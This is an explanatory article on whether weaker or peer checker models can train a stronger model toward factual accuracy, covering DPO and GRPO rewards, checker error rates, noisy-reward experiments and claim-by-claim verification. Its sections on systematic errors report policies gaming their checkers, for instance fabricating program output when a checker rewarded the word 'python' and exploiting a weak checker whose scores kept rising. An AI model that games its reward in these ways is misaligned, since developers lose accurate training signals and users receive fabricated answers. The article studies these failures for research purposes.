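# Can weaker or peer models supervise a stronger model on factual grounding?

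## Background: factual grounding, model feedback and what it means to surpass the checker

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers commonly call a statement a hallucination if it is false or if it is not supported by a source the model was given. One remedy is further training, in which the model writes several answers, a judge decides which are more truthful, and an update makes the model more likely to write those. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that judges its answers is called the checker.

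Most early work used a checker much more capable than the policy. The developer of the most capable model has no such checker. Can a weaker checker, or a peer about as capable as the policy, supervise it instead? And can the policy become more reliable than its checker?

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, gives a typical case. A photograph shows a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet on a white brick wall, with H and I in yellow to spell "hi". A model described all of this correctly, but added that the artist's signature was in small white text in the bottom right corner of the mural. The artist's name is actually in black text below the mural. An automated judge caught the mistake with the help of a list of facts about the picture written by human annotators. A checker used in training usually has only the picture.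 Even with such lists, the judge missed about a fifth of the contradictions that human raters had marked, and more than a third of its contradiction verdicts were wrong.

### Grounding in a source and accuracy about the world

The signature error is a failure of grounding in a supplied source. A model can also be wrong about the world without a supplied source, and either error can occur without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Olympics. Suppose a document states that the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars. If a model is asked where they took place according to the document and answers Paris, its answer is true but unsupported. Conversely, a model whose training data ends in 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest host, which is consistent with its training data but out of date.

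Terminology varies. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with a source and "factuality" for agreement with the real world. Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for conflicts with the prompt or the training data, and would treat the Tokyo answer as a separate problem. A wider definition of "hallucination" is more convenient for training, since a checker should reject both the Paris answer and the Tokyo one.

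A checker that has the source needs only to compare the answer with the text in its prompt. Without a source, it must either know the fact from training or search for it. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on both abilities in late 2025. When writing answers grounded in a document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 69.9% and the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On factual questions answered from memory, Flash scored 30.6% and Pro 76.4%. On a different set of questions, with a search engine, Flash scored 60.0% and Pro 83.8%. These scores measure answering, which is a somewhat different skill from checking. Still, the same two models are peers on one task and far apart on another, so whether a checker counts as weaker depends on the task being measured.

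Some claims are hard to check even when the checker has the source. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 65 volunteers to verify statements about images. Five people checked each item, and each had 20 seconds. People immediately reject a caption that calls a plainly cloudy sky "clear and cloudless", but they struggle with one that calls a boat "wooden", because the picture hardly shows what the boat is made of. Models struggled with the same items. Before any special training, the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 66% of the questions built around obvious errors and 38% of those built around elusive ones. A checker of that quality would be weakest on the claims whose errors a human reviewer is also least likely to notice.

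### How verdicts become training

The usual approach starts with several answers to one prompt. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method for image models, varies only the random seed between answers, so that they differ more in content than in style. The checker then scores each answer, and the scores are used to form preference pairs, in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better.

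In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe one version in detail. They sampled ten answers for each of about 4,000 prompts. An automated tool called VeriScore split each answer into claims and had a language model compare every claim with web search results. An answer's score was its factual precision, the share of its claims that the search results supported. For each prompt, they kept the pair of answers with the widest gap in precision, provided the gap exceeded 0.1 and the two lengths differed by no more than a tenth. This left about 3,700 pairs. The length condition matters because deleting false statements shortens an answer, so a model trained on pairs in which the more precise answer is shorter can learn to be brief instead of accurate.

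The most common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It compares the policy with a frozen copy of itself from before training, the reference model. Every answer y to a prompt x then has an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

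Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift. (The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared.) With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made twice as likely has an implicit reward of about 0.07, and one that training has made half as likely has about −0.07. The loss for a pair is

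−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

DPO uses only the checker's label, not its confidence, even when the checker has marked the wrong answer as better. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ( r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred) ), where r is the implicit reward. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether or not its label is correct. Later, the weight grows for pairs that the policy still ranks against the label. If most labels are right and the policy has learned the pattern, the mislabeled pairs are likely to be among those with the largest weights.

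Reinforcement learning works on a score directly. The policy writes an answer, receives a reward for it, and adjusts so as to raise its average reward, minus a penalty (again scaled by β) for drifting from the reference model. Chen and colleagues used a variant called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Their score for an answer with F supported claims out of T was

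F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a model judges the answer better than the original model's, otherwise 0]

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. High precision alone is too easy to achieve, since an answer containing only one fact is 100% precise if that fact is correct. The second term therefore rewards detail, and the third discourages true statements that do not address the question. Unlike in DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the checker has to judge whatever the policy writes next, including kinds of answers that did not exist when training began. A systematic weakness in the checker can therefore do more damage.

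### From human raters to stronger models

Both methods originally relied on human raters. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of them with a language model that chose the less harmful of two replies, while people still judged which was more helpful. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared human and AI feedback directly. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline fine-tuned only on example summaries 71% of the time. They preferred the model trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

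In that comparison, the labeler was Google's PaLM 2 Large and the policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Feedback from a larger model soon became normal practice. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate some 256,000 answers on truthfulness and three other qualities. They argued that human feedback is limited by money, time and knowledge, and that model feedback improves as the labeler becomes more capable. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, did the same for image models with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether the image supported it, and its overall preferences agreed with those of human annotators in 83.1% of a sample of 100 comparisons. Its own answers scored far above those of the open models in the study, 4.59 against 3.62 for the model they went on to train, though GPT-4V assigned those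 scores and may have favored its own style. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* also reports that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects a picture contained, and how many.

When the labeler is stronger than the policy, an improvement in the policy is hard to interpret. The feedback method may have worked, or the policy may have just absorbed some of what the labeler knew. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that the second explanation mostly held for the popular open pipelines of the time. Those pipelines first trained the policy to imitate answers from a weaker teacher such as GPT-3.5, then applied feedback from GPT-4. Imitating GPT-4's answers from the start worked better than the two-stage procedure. Using a peer or weaker checker is a more informative test because knowledge absorbed from the checker mostly can't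 explain the improvement.

Some early results were encouraging. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter model trained for labeling gave feedback to a policy ten times its size, and that this feedback sometimes worked better than GPT-4's. But both studies measured general preference. A reader can prefer a summary because it is clear, and a small model can learn to recognize clarity without knowing whether the summary is true. According to *Position* (2026), training on a model's own judgments depends on good behavior being easier to verify than to generate. That is plausible for a claim about a picture but much less so for the date of an obscure battle,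 because a model that cannot recall the date will not reliably recognize it either.

### Three yardsticks

"More reliable than its checker" can mean three different things.

**The checker as writer.** In this test, both models answer the same prompts, and the policy passes if its answers contain fewer hallucinations than the checker's. This is easy to measure, but a model can also lower its count by declining to answer. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the from-memory questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined far more often, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. A hallucination rate should therefore be reported with a count of true statements. For the policy that Chen and colleagues trained, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average while the number of supported statements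 rose by 23%.

**The checker as judge.** In this sense, the policy surpasses the checker if the share of its statements that are true is higher than the share of the checker's verdicts that are right. This is the more literal meaning, since the policy learned from the checker's verdicts and never from its writing. But verdict accuracy depends on which claims the checker sees. If 85 of a policy's 100 claims are true, a checker that accepts them all is right 85 times and ties with the policy. A checker scores lower only if it rejects more true claims than false ones, so the policy can surpass the checker on the policy's own output only if most of the checker's rejections are mistakes. A fixed set with equal numbers of true and false claims avoids this problem, but the policy would not produce that mixture itself.

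**The correct-label ceiling.** Ask how close the policy comes to what it would have reached with correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who fine-tuned strong models on weaker models' labels, express this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the weaker model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after training on the weaker model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 70 and 80, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. The shortfall can be substantial. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Llama model trained on another model's verdicts gave 18 wrong answers per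 100 new questions, while the same model trained on the answer key gave 11.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the weak and strong models do the same task, mostly binary classification, so the weak model's answers are also its verdicts and the first two yardsticks coincide. The two yardsticks can differ when the policy writes and the checker only judges. In an invented example that shows how far, one policy describes photographs and another writes short biographies from memory, each with its own checker. Verdict accuracy is measured on a test set in which half the claims are false.

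| | Photographs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| True claims when the checker writes | 80% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts when the checker judges | 90% | 70% |
| True claims by the policy before training | 80% | 84% |
| True claims after training on the checker's verdicts | 85% | 85% |
| True claims after training on correct labels | 95% | 95% |

The photograph policy's statements are now true 85% of the time, compared with 80% for statements the checker writes itself. The checker's verdicts are still more reliable than the policy's statements, since 90% of them are correct. If the checker's own writing is used as the weak score, the policy's PGR is 5/15, or about 0.33.

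The biography policy was already at 84% before training, and the checker's verdicts added only one of the eleven points that correct labels would have added. It still looks better on all three yardsticks. It beats its checker as a writer and as a judge, and its PGR is 20/30, or about 0.67. None of these yardsticks includes the policy's score before training, so they don't show how little the verdicts added.

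## How a fallible checker can still improve a better writer

A checker can make many mistakes and still be useful, provided it accepts true claims more often than false ones. Two rates describe its behavior. The true-acceptance rate t is the share of the policy's true claims that the checker accepts, and the false-acceptance rate f is the share of the policy's false claims that it accepts. If a share p of the policy's claims is true, then pt of all claims are true and accepted, and (1 − p)f are false and accepted. Discarding every rejected claim leaves a set in which the true share is

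pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 80% of a policy's claims are true, and a checker accepts true claims at a rate of t = 0.85 and false ones at a rate of f = 0.40. Out of 100 claims, the checker accepts 68 of the 80 true ones and 8 of the 20 false ones. It judges 80 claims correctly (those 68, plus the 12 false ones it rejects), so its verdicts are only as reliable as the policy's claims. Removing the claims it rejects still raises the share that are true from 80% to 89.5% (68 of 76). It also removes 12 true claims, or 15% of those the policy wrote.

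The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a claim is true start at 4 to 1, and the check multiplies them by t/f, here 2.125, to give 8.5 to 1. A second check with the same rates and independent mistakes multiplies them by 2.125 again, to about 18 to 1, so 94.8% of the remaining claims are true. Together, the two checks remove 22 of the 80 true claims.

A check raises the share of claims that are true whenever the checker keeps a larger fraction of the true claims (t) than of the false ones (f). If a writer produces 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and t and f are both 0.60, the checker keeps 48 true claims and 12 false ones, and the share stays at 80%. If t is 0.50 and f is 0.70, it keeps 40 true and 14 false, and the share falls to 74%.

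A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can improve the policy. A checker that accepts every claim is right as often as the policy but improves nothing. A strict checker with t = 0.50 and f = 0.10 judges only 58 of the 100 claims correctly, but 95% of the claims it keeps are true. It suits a developer who can accept losing half of the policy's true claims.

It is hard to find checkers whose mistakes are independent. If the second check repeats the first one's verdicts, the true share stays at 89.5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised t from 0.931 to 0.955, but it also raised f from 0.507 to 0.534, so t/f fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't remove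 an error that most judges share. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, the extra verdicts cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%.

### Why the rates must come from the policy's own claims

Developers usually know a checker's accuracy from a benchmark, whose false statements may come from other, often weaker, models. A better writer's errors are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. As the writers became stronger, the checkers accepted slightly more of their correct answers and many more of their wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the share of wrong answers rejected in that experiment fell from 0.68 to 0.17, which means that f, the share accepted,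 rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At f = 0.83, even a checker that accepts 95% of true claims would raise a policy from 80% true claims to only 82%.

Program tests show the same pattern. Iyengar found that the standard tests for a set of coding problems passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o.

Setting a separate passing score for each writer can undo some of this, but only if the checker gives scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 reward models, which score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When each Llama model had its own passing score, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9.

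Averages over many topics can also mislead. Suppose a policy writes 100 claims about famous people, 95 of them true, and 100 about obscure people, 50 of them true. The checker can't tell true claims from false ones within either group, but it accepts 90% of claims about famous people and 30% of claims about obscure people. Over all 200 claims, it accepts 69% of the true ones (t = 0.69) and 35% of the false ones (f = 0.35), so it looks useful. Filtering with it raises the share of true claims from 72.5% to about 84%, but only because it rejects more of the claims about obscure people. It would not help most training methods, because they compare answers to the same prompt.

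### Random and systematic errors

Filtering discards claims after the policy has written them, while training changes what the policy writes next. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described above, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above its group's average. Suppose each answer is a single claim that earns 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. With the rates from the first example, the average reward is 0.76. True claims earn 0.85 on average, 0.09 above the group average, and false claims earn 0.40, 0.36 below it. In general, true claims are above the average by (1 − p)(t − f) and false claims are below it by p(t − f). Improvement again requires t to exceed f.

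Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where repeated updates of this kind lead, in a mathematical model they call RLVεR. For one prompt, the share p of correct answers changes at a speed proportional to

((t − f) / s) · p²(1 − p)²

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If t stays above f, then p keeps rising toward 1. A bad checker makes learning slower but doesn't change where it ends. In this model, a policy trained for long enough can become far more reliable than its checker.

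The result depends on the checker's errors being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer. If the policy writes a certain false claim 1,000 times during training, a checker with random errors accepts it about 400 times, and it accepts a true claim written equally often about 850 times. Individual verdicts are unreliable, but over many examples the checker clearly accepts true claims more often than false ones.

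A checker with systematic errors might instead accept the same 8 false claims and reject the same 12 true ones every time. Its t and f are still 0.85 and 0.40. Training can remove the 24 claims it rejects, leaving 76, of which 68 (89.5%) are true. Further training can't raise that percentage, because the 8 false claims receive the same reward as the 68 true ones. It can lower it if the false claims are easier for the policy to produce and the policy begins to write them more often.

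A checker's verdicts alone won't reveal whether it is accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The entire training record, including prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients, would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't detect the accepted errors, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers.

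The developer therefore needs some correct labels from elsewhere, and these become less informative as the policy improves. If people label 200 claims from a policy that is right 80% of the time, about 40 will be false, which is enough to estimate an f of 0.40 to within about 0.15. If the policy is right 95% of the time, only about 10 will be false, and the margin grows to about 0.30.

### What verdicts can change

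Training on verdicts changes how often the policy makes claims it can already make. If the policy gives the correct birth year for an explorer in three answers out of ten, a checker that favors the correct year can raise that proportion. But if the policy never gives the correct year, there is no correct answer to reward, and in Rad and colleagues' formula the speed of learning is zero when p is zero. Even a checker that can identify the correct year can't teach it through verdicts alone until the policy happens to produce it. If neither model can identify the correct year, the checker's verdicts can't favor it.

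In that last case, the policy can still learn to leave the year out. How readily it does so depends on the rewards as well as the checker. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point, a rejected claim loses c points and saying nothing earns 0. Stating a claim then has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above c/(1 + c). With a perfect checker and c = 1, the policy should state whatever is more than 50% likely to be true. With t = 0.85, f = 0.40 and random errors, a claim that is true with probability q has a 0.40 + 0.45q chance of acceptance, so the checker's leniency makes even a guess worth stating if q exceeds 22%. Raising the penalty to 9 creates the opposite problem. The required chance of acceptance is now 90%, but the checker accepts even claims that are certain to be true only 85% of the time, so the policy does best by never stating anything.

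### Training with deliberately noisy rewards

Several groups tested these ideas in 2026 on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model using rewards from an automatic checker, such as a set of program tests. Most added errors to a reliable checker. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

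| t | f | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

Learning changed direction at t = f, as the theory predicts. The experiment couldn't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, because every run stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind. In ordinary practice, catching up may be impossible. Rad and colleagues show that when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy settles short of perfection, and the shortfall grows as t − f shrinks.

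At t − f = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues advise particular caution about false acceptances, but their formula suggests that this depends on how good the model is, because learning is faster when rewards vary less. If the model solves 12.8% of problems, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer gives few rewards, so they vary little, and the formula predicts learning more than twice as fast as with the lenient checker. If the model is already right 80% of the time, the lenient checker accepts nearly everything, so its rewards vary less and the model learns faster with it. A good writer may therefore lose more from false rejections when the checker's errors are random.

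Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and reversed every test result in a chosen share of groups. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 late in training, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within 0.01 of that, and with 30% it fell by 0.02. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. These are averages over a few runs, and at 20% noise the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 0.029.

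This kind of noise is unusually mild. Reversing the grades for a whole group reverses every comparison in it, so at 30% noise, 70% of groups push the policy in the right direction and 30% push it in the opposite direction, leaving 40% of the original signal on average. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the grades of individual answers, which scrambles the comparisons within a group, noise of only 10% lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the experiment does not test the effect of lasting blind spots.

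The same study includes one real test of a weaker checker. A language model read the programs and predicted which tests they would pass, instead of running them. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, which was half the policy's size. With the smaller checker, the policy's score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the checker gave it kept rising, a common sign that a policy is exploiting its checker. Even so, the policy ended well above its starting score of 0.487. Both checkers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the results the smaller one accepted were less often correct. Each figure comes from a single run.

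### When errors stop being harmless

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors in training on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejections of correct answers also mostly delayed it, because the model being trained learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model switched to another format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

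Systematic false acceptances were worse, because training reinforces errors that the checker consistently rewards. One checker accepted answers that were merely close to correct. Within about 50 updates, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, and learning stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and mostly still did the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

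The checker's false-acceptance rate before training didn't predict how well the policies performed afterward. Egashira and colleagues restricted the near misses that the checker accepted to those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-acceptance rate, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

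Errors can also be systematic without giving the policy a general trick to exploit. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with an answer key that contained wrong answers the same model had produced. Replacing 10% of the key with these answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of it lowered accuracy by 9.8. Training on the fully wrong key worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. When the key is wrong for a problem, the model is rewarded for its own mistake and not for the correct answer, so t is below f for that problem whatever the average over the dataset. Algorithms designed to correct for noise didn't help. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 real examples from a database-query dataset, 62% of which had contained annotation errors. Training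 on the original versions gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that "good enough" and "destructive" describe different kinds of noise. Results were favorable when the noise consisted of random reversals and unfavorable when the errors followed the model's own mistakes.

### From mathematics and code to facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The condition that t must exceed f follows from algebra, so it also applies to factual claims. The finding that stronger writers make errors that are harder to detect probably applies too, since Zhou and colleagues included knowledge questions. The tolerance for 20 or 30% noise is much less likely to carry over.

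A factual checker's errors are usually systematic. A checker that has learned a popular misconception will tend to accept it every time, and a policy trained on similar text may well have learned it too. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys resemble these errors more closely than reversed test results do, and the wrong keys did harm even at 10%.

False rejections may also do more harm with facts than with arithmetic. If a checker rejects a correct sum because of its format, the policy can write the number another way. If it always rejects a true but obscure fact, rewording may not help, and the policy learns to leave the fact out. Such rejections are probably most common on difficult subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, checkers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained on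 verdicts like these could become more accurate on average partly by saying less about obscure subjects.

Facts are also harder to discover through practice. Zhu and Kang found that after training with a correct answer key, their model could solve problems it had previously failed in several attempts. A model can reach a new solution by combining steps it already knows, but it can't work out an explorer's birth year that way.

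## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

The rates t and f describe verdicts on single claims, but a policy writes whole answers. A detailed description of a photograph can contain a dozen claims, most of them true. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues split each answer into claims, check them one at a time and count the rejections. They call this divide and conquer.

### From an answer to a score

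A text model reads the question and the answer and lists the factual claims in the answer as self-contained sentences, leaving out opinions. One such claim is "The clock reads around 11:20." The model then rewrites each claim as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

The checker, an image model, receives the picture and one question at a time, and doesn't have to explain its answers. A program compares the probabilities the checker gives to "yes" and "no", and rejects the claim if "no" is more likely. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a claim with 0.55 for "no" and 0.40 for "yes" counts the same as one with 0.98 and 0.01. The answer's score is the negative of the number of rejected claims, so an answer with two rejections scores −2 and beats one that scores −3. For each prompt, Yu and colleagues randomly pick at most two pairs of answers whose scores differ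 and use them as preference pairs.

Each of these steps is easier than judging the whole answer at once. To grade a whole description, a checker must find the claims, compare each one with the picture, decide how much each error matters, and produce a score that is consistent across answers. After splitting, the text model finds the claims and ordinary code adds up the results. The checker only answers short questions about a picture, which image models are trained on heavily. It also never sees the rest of the answer, so a well-written paragraph can't make a false detail more believable.

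Even when an image model checks its own answers, it also gets help from a text model, which prepares the questions. Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to do this, using 2,000 examples from a version almost nine times its size.

### How reliable one comparison is

Suppose the checker has the rates from the earlier example, t = 0.85 and f = 0.40, so it rejects 15% of true claims and 60% of false ones. It compares two answers of ten claims each, the first with one false claim and the second with three. On average, it rejects 9 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.95 claims in the first answer and 7 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.85 in the second.

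The difference of 0.9 is small compared with chance variation. If the checker's errors are independent, the better answer gets fewer rejections about 60% of the time, the worse answer gets fewer about 20% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. RLAIF-V discards ties, so about 74% of the remaining labels are correct. A single label is unreliable, but over thousands of pairs the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by almost three to one. Adding more pairs doesn't fix systematic errors, such as when the checker mistakes the same shadow for a dog in every answer about a picture.

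A raw count of rejected claims also favors short answers, which usually contain fewer errors. Even true claims add to the count, because the checker rejects 15% of them. A five-claim answer with two false claims has 1.65 expected rejections. On average it scores better than the ten-claim answer with one false claim, even though 40% of its claims are false, compared with 10% in the longer answer.

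To counter this, Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length. Training on the remaining pairs does little to reward shorter answers. They also tried dividing the number of rejections by the number of claims, but this worked worse than the raw count. Agreement with human judgment fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and after training, 27.1% of the policy's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 13.3% for the raw count. A policy can also improve its percentage by padding an answer with trivial claims.

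### Training with and without splitting

To measure what splitting contributes, Yu and colleagues also had the same checker give each answer an overall score. The model being trained was LLaVA 1.5, an open image model with 7 billion parameters, and the main checker was LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion. They repeated the test with a 12-billion-parameter checker and with existing whole-answer ratings from GPT-4V.

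| Feedback | Pairs that agreed with human judgment | Descriptions with a nonexistent object |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5% |
| Whole-answer scores, 34B checker | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Split claims, 34B checker | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Split claims, 12B checker | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Whole-answer ratings, GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Without splitting answers into claims, the policy barely improved. Its accuracy on a separate set of yes-or-no questions about images stayed at 73.5%, while splitting raised it to 80.5%.

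The training results are stronger evidence than the agreement rates. A pair counted as agreeing if people thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the other one, so ties counted as agreement. If people considered a third of the pairs equal, labels chosen by coin flip would also reach the 66.7% agreement rate. The sample may also have been small, since 66.7%, 90.0% and 96.7% are what 20, 27 and 29 pairs out of 30 would give.

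The experiment changed more than the splitting, however. The prompt for whole-answer scores listed several criteria and asked about helpfulness as well as accuracy, so part of the gap may come from asking a narrower question. The GPT-4V ratings also covered answers from other models, whose mistakes may differ from LLaVA's. All three checkers were also stronger writers than the policy, with nonexistent objects appearing in their own descriptions 12.6 to 19.4% of the time. The table shows that splitting makes a checker much more useful, but training with a true peer needs a separate test.

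### FActScore and Factored Verification

Claim-by-claim checking became popular as a way to measure accuracy before it was used for RLAIF-V. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems to write biographies. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. A single verdict on such a sentence would be partly wrong, so the researchers divided each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. The FActScore is the share of a biography's atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts that the model agreed to answer. Human annotators gave ChatGPT 58.3% and an older model, InstructGPT, 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, got 71.5%.

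Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. They gave a model some Wikipedia passages and one atomic fact, followed by "True or False?", and took the more probable word as the verdict. RLAIF-V compares "yes" and "no" in the same way.

A checker can get the average score right while misjudging individual facts. A small Llama model, combined with a second statistical test, came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT, used as the checker with the same kind of passages, overestimated the two scores by 5.1 and 6.8 points, yet it judged individual facts more accurately. Most of its errors were false acceptances, which raised the average, while the Llama system's false acceptances and false rejections canceled out. Errors that cancel out are harmless in a leaderboard, but in training, a false acceptance in one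 answer and a false rejection in another can reverse a preference pair.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, used separate checks both to grade answers and to correct them. They began with pairs of summaries in which one summary contained a subtle error. ChatGPT classified 71.2% of the summaries correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, but only 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. This comparison isolates the effect of separate checks better than the RLAIF-V experiment does. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from separate checks, scoring 76.2% with them and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary.

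They then had models summarize the abstracts of eight scientific papers. A critic model compared each sentence with the abstracts it cited, and the writer model revised the summary. Neither model was trained for this. GPT-4's summaries initially contained 1.55 hallucinations on average. Criticism from ChatGPT, the weaker model, lowered this to 1.19, and GPT-4's own sentence-by-sentence criticism lowered it to 0.51. When GPT-4 instead criticized its summary as a whole, the average rose to 2.13, but the prompt demanded very harsh feedback, which may have encouraged false objections.

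GPT-4 also served as the judge that counted these hallucinations. With ChatGPT as the judge, the numbers change considerably.

| Writer | Critic | Hallucinations per summary, GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.51 | – |
| ChatGPT | None | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

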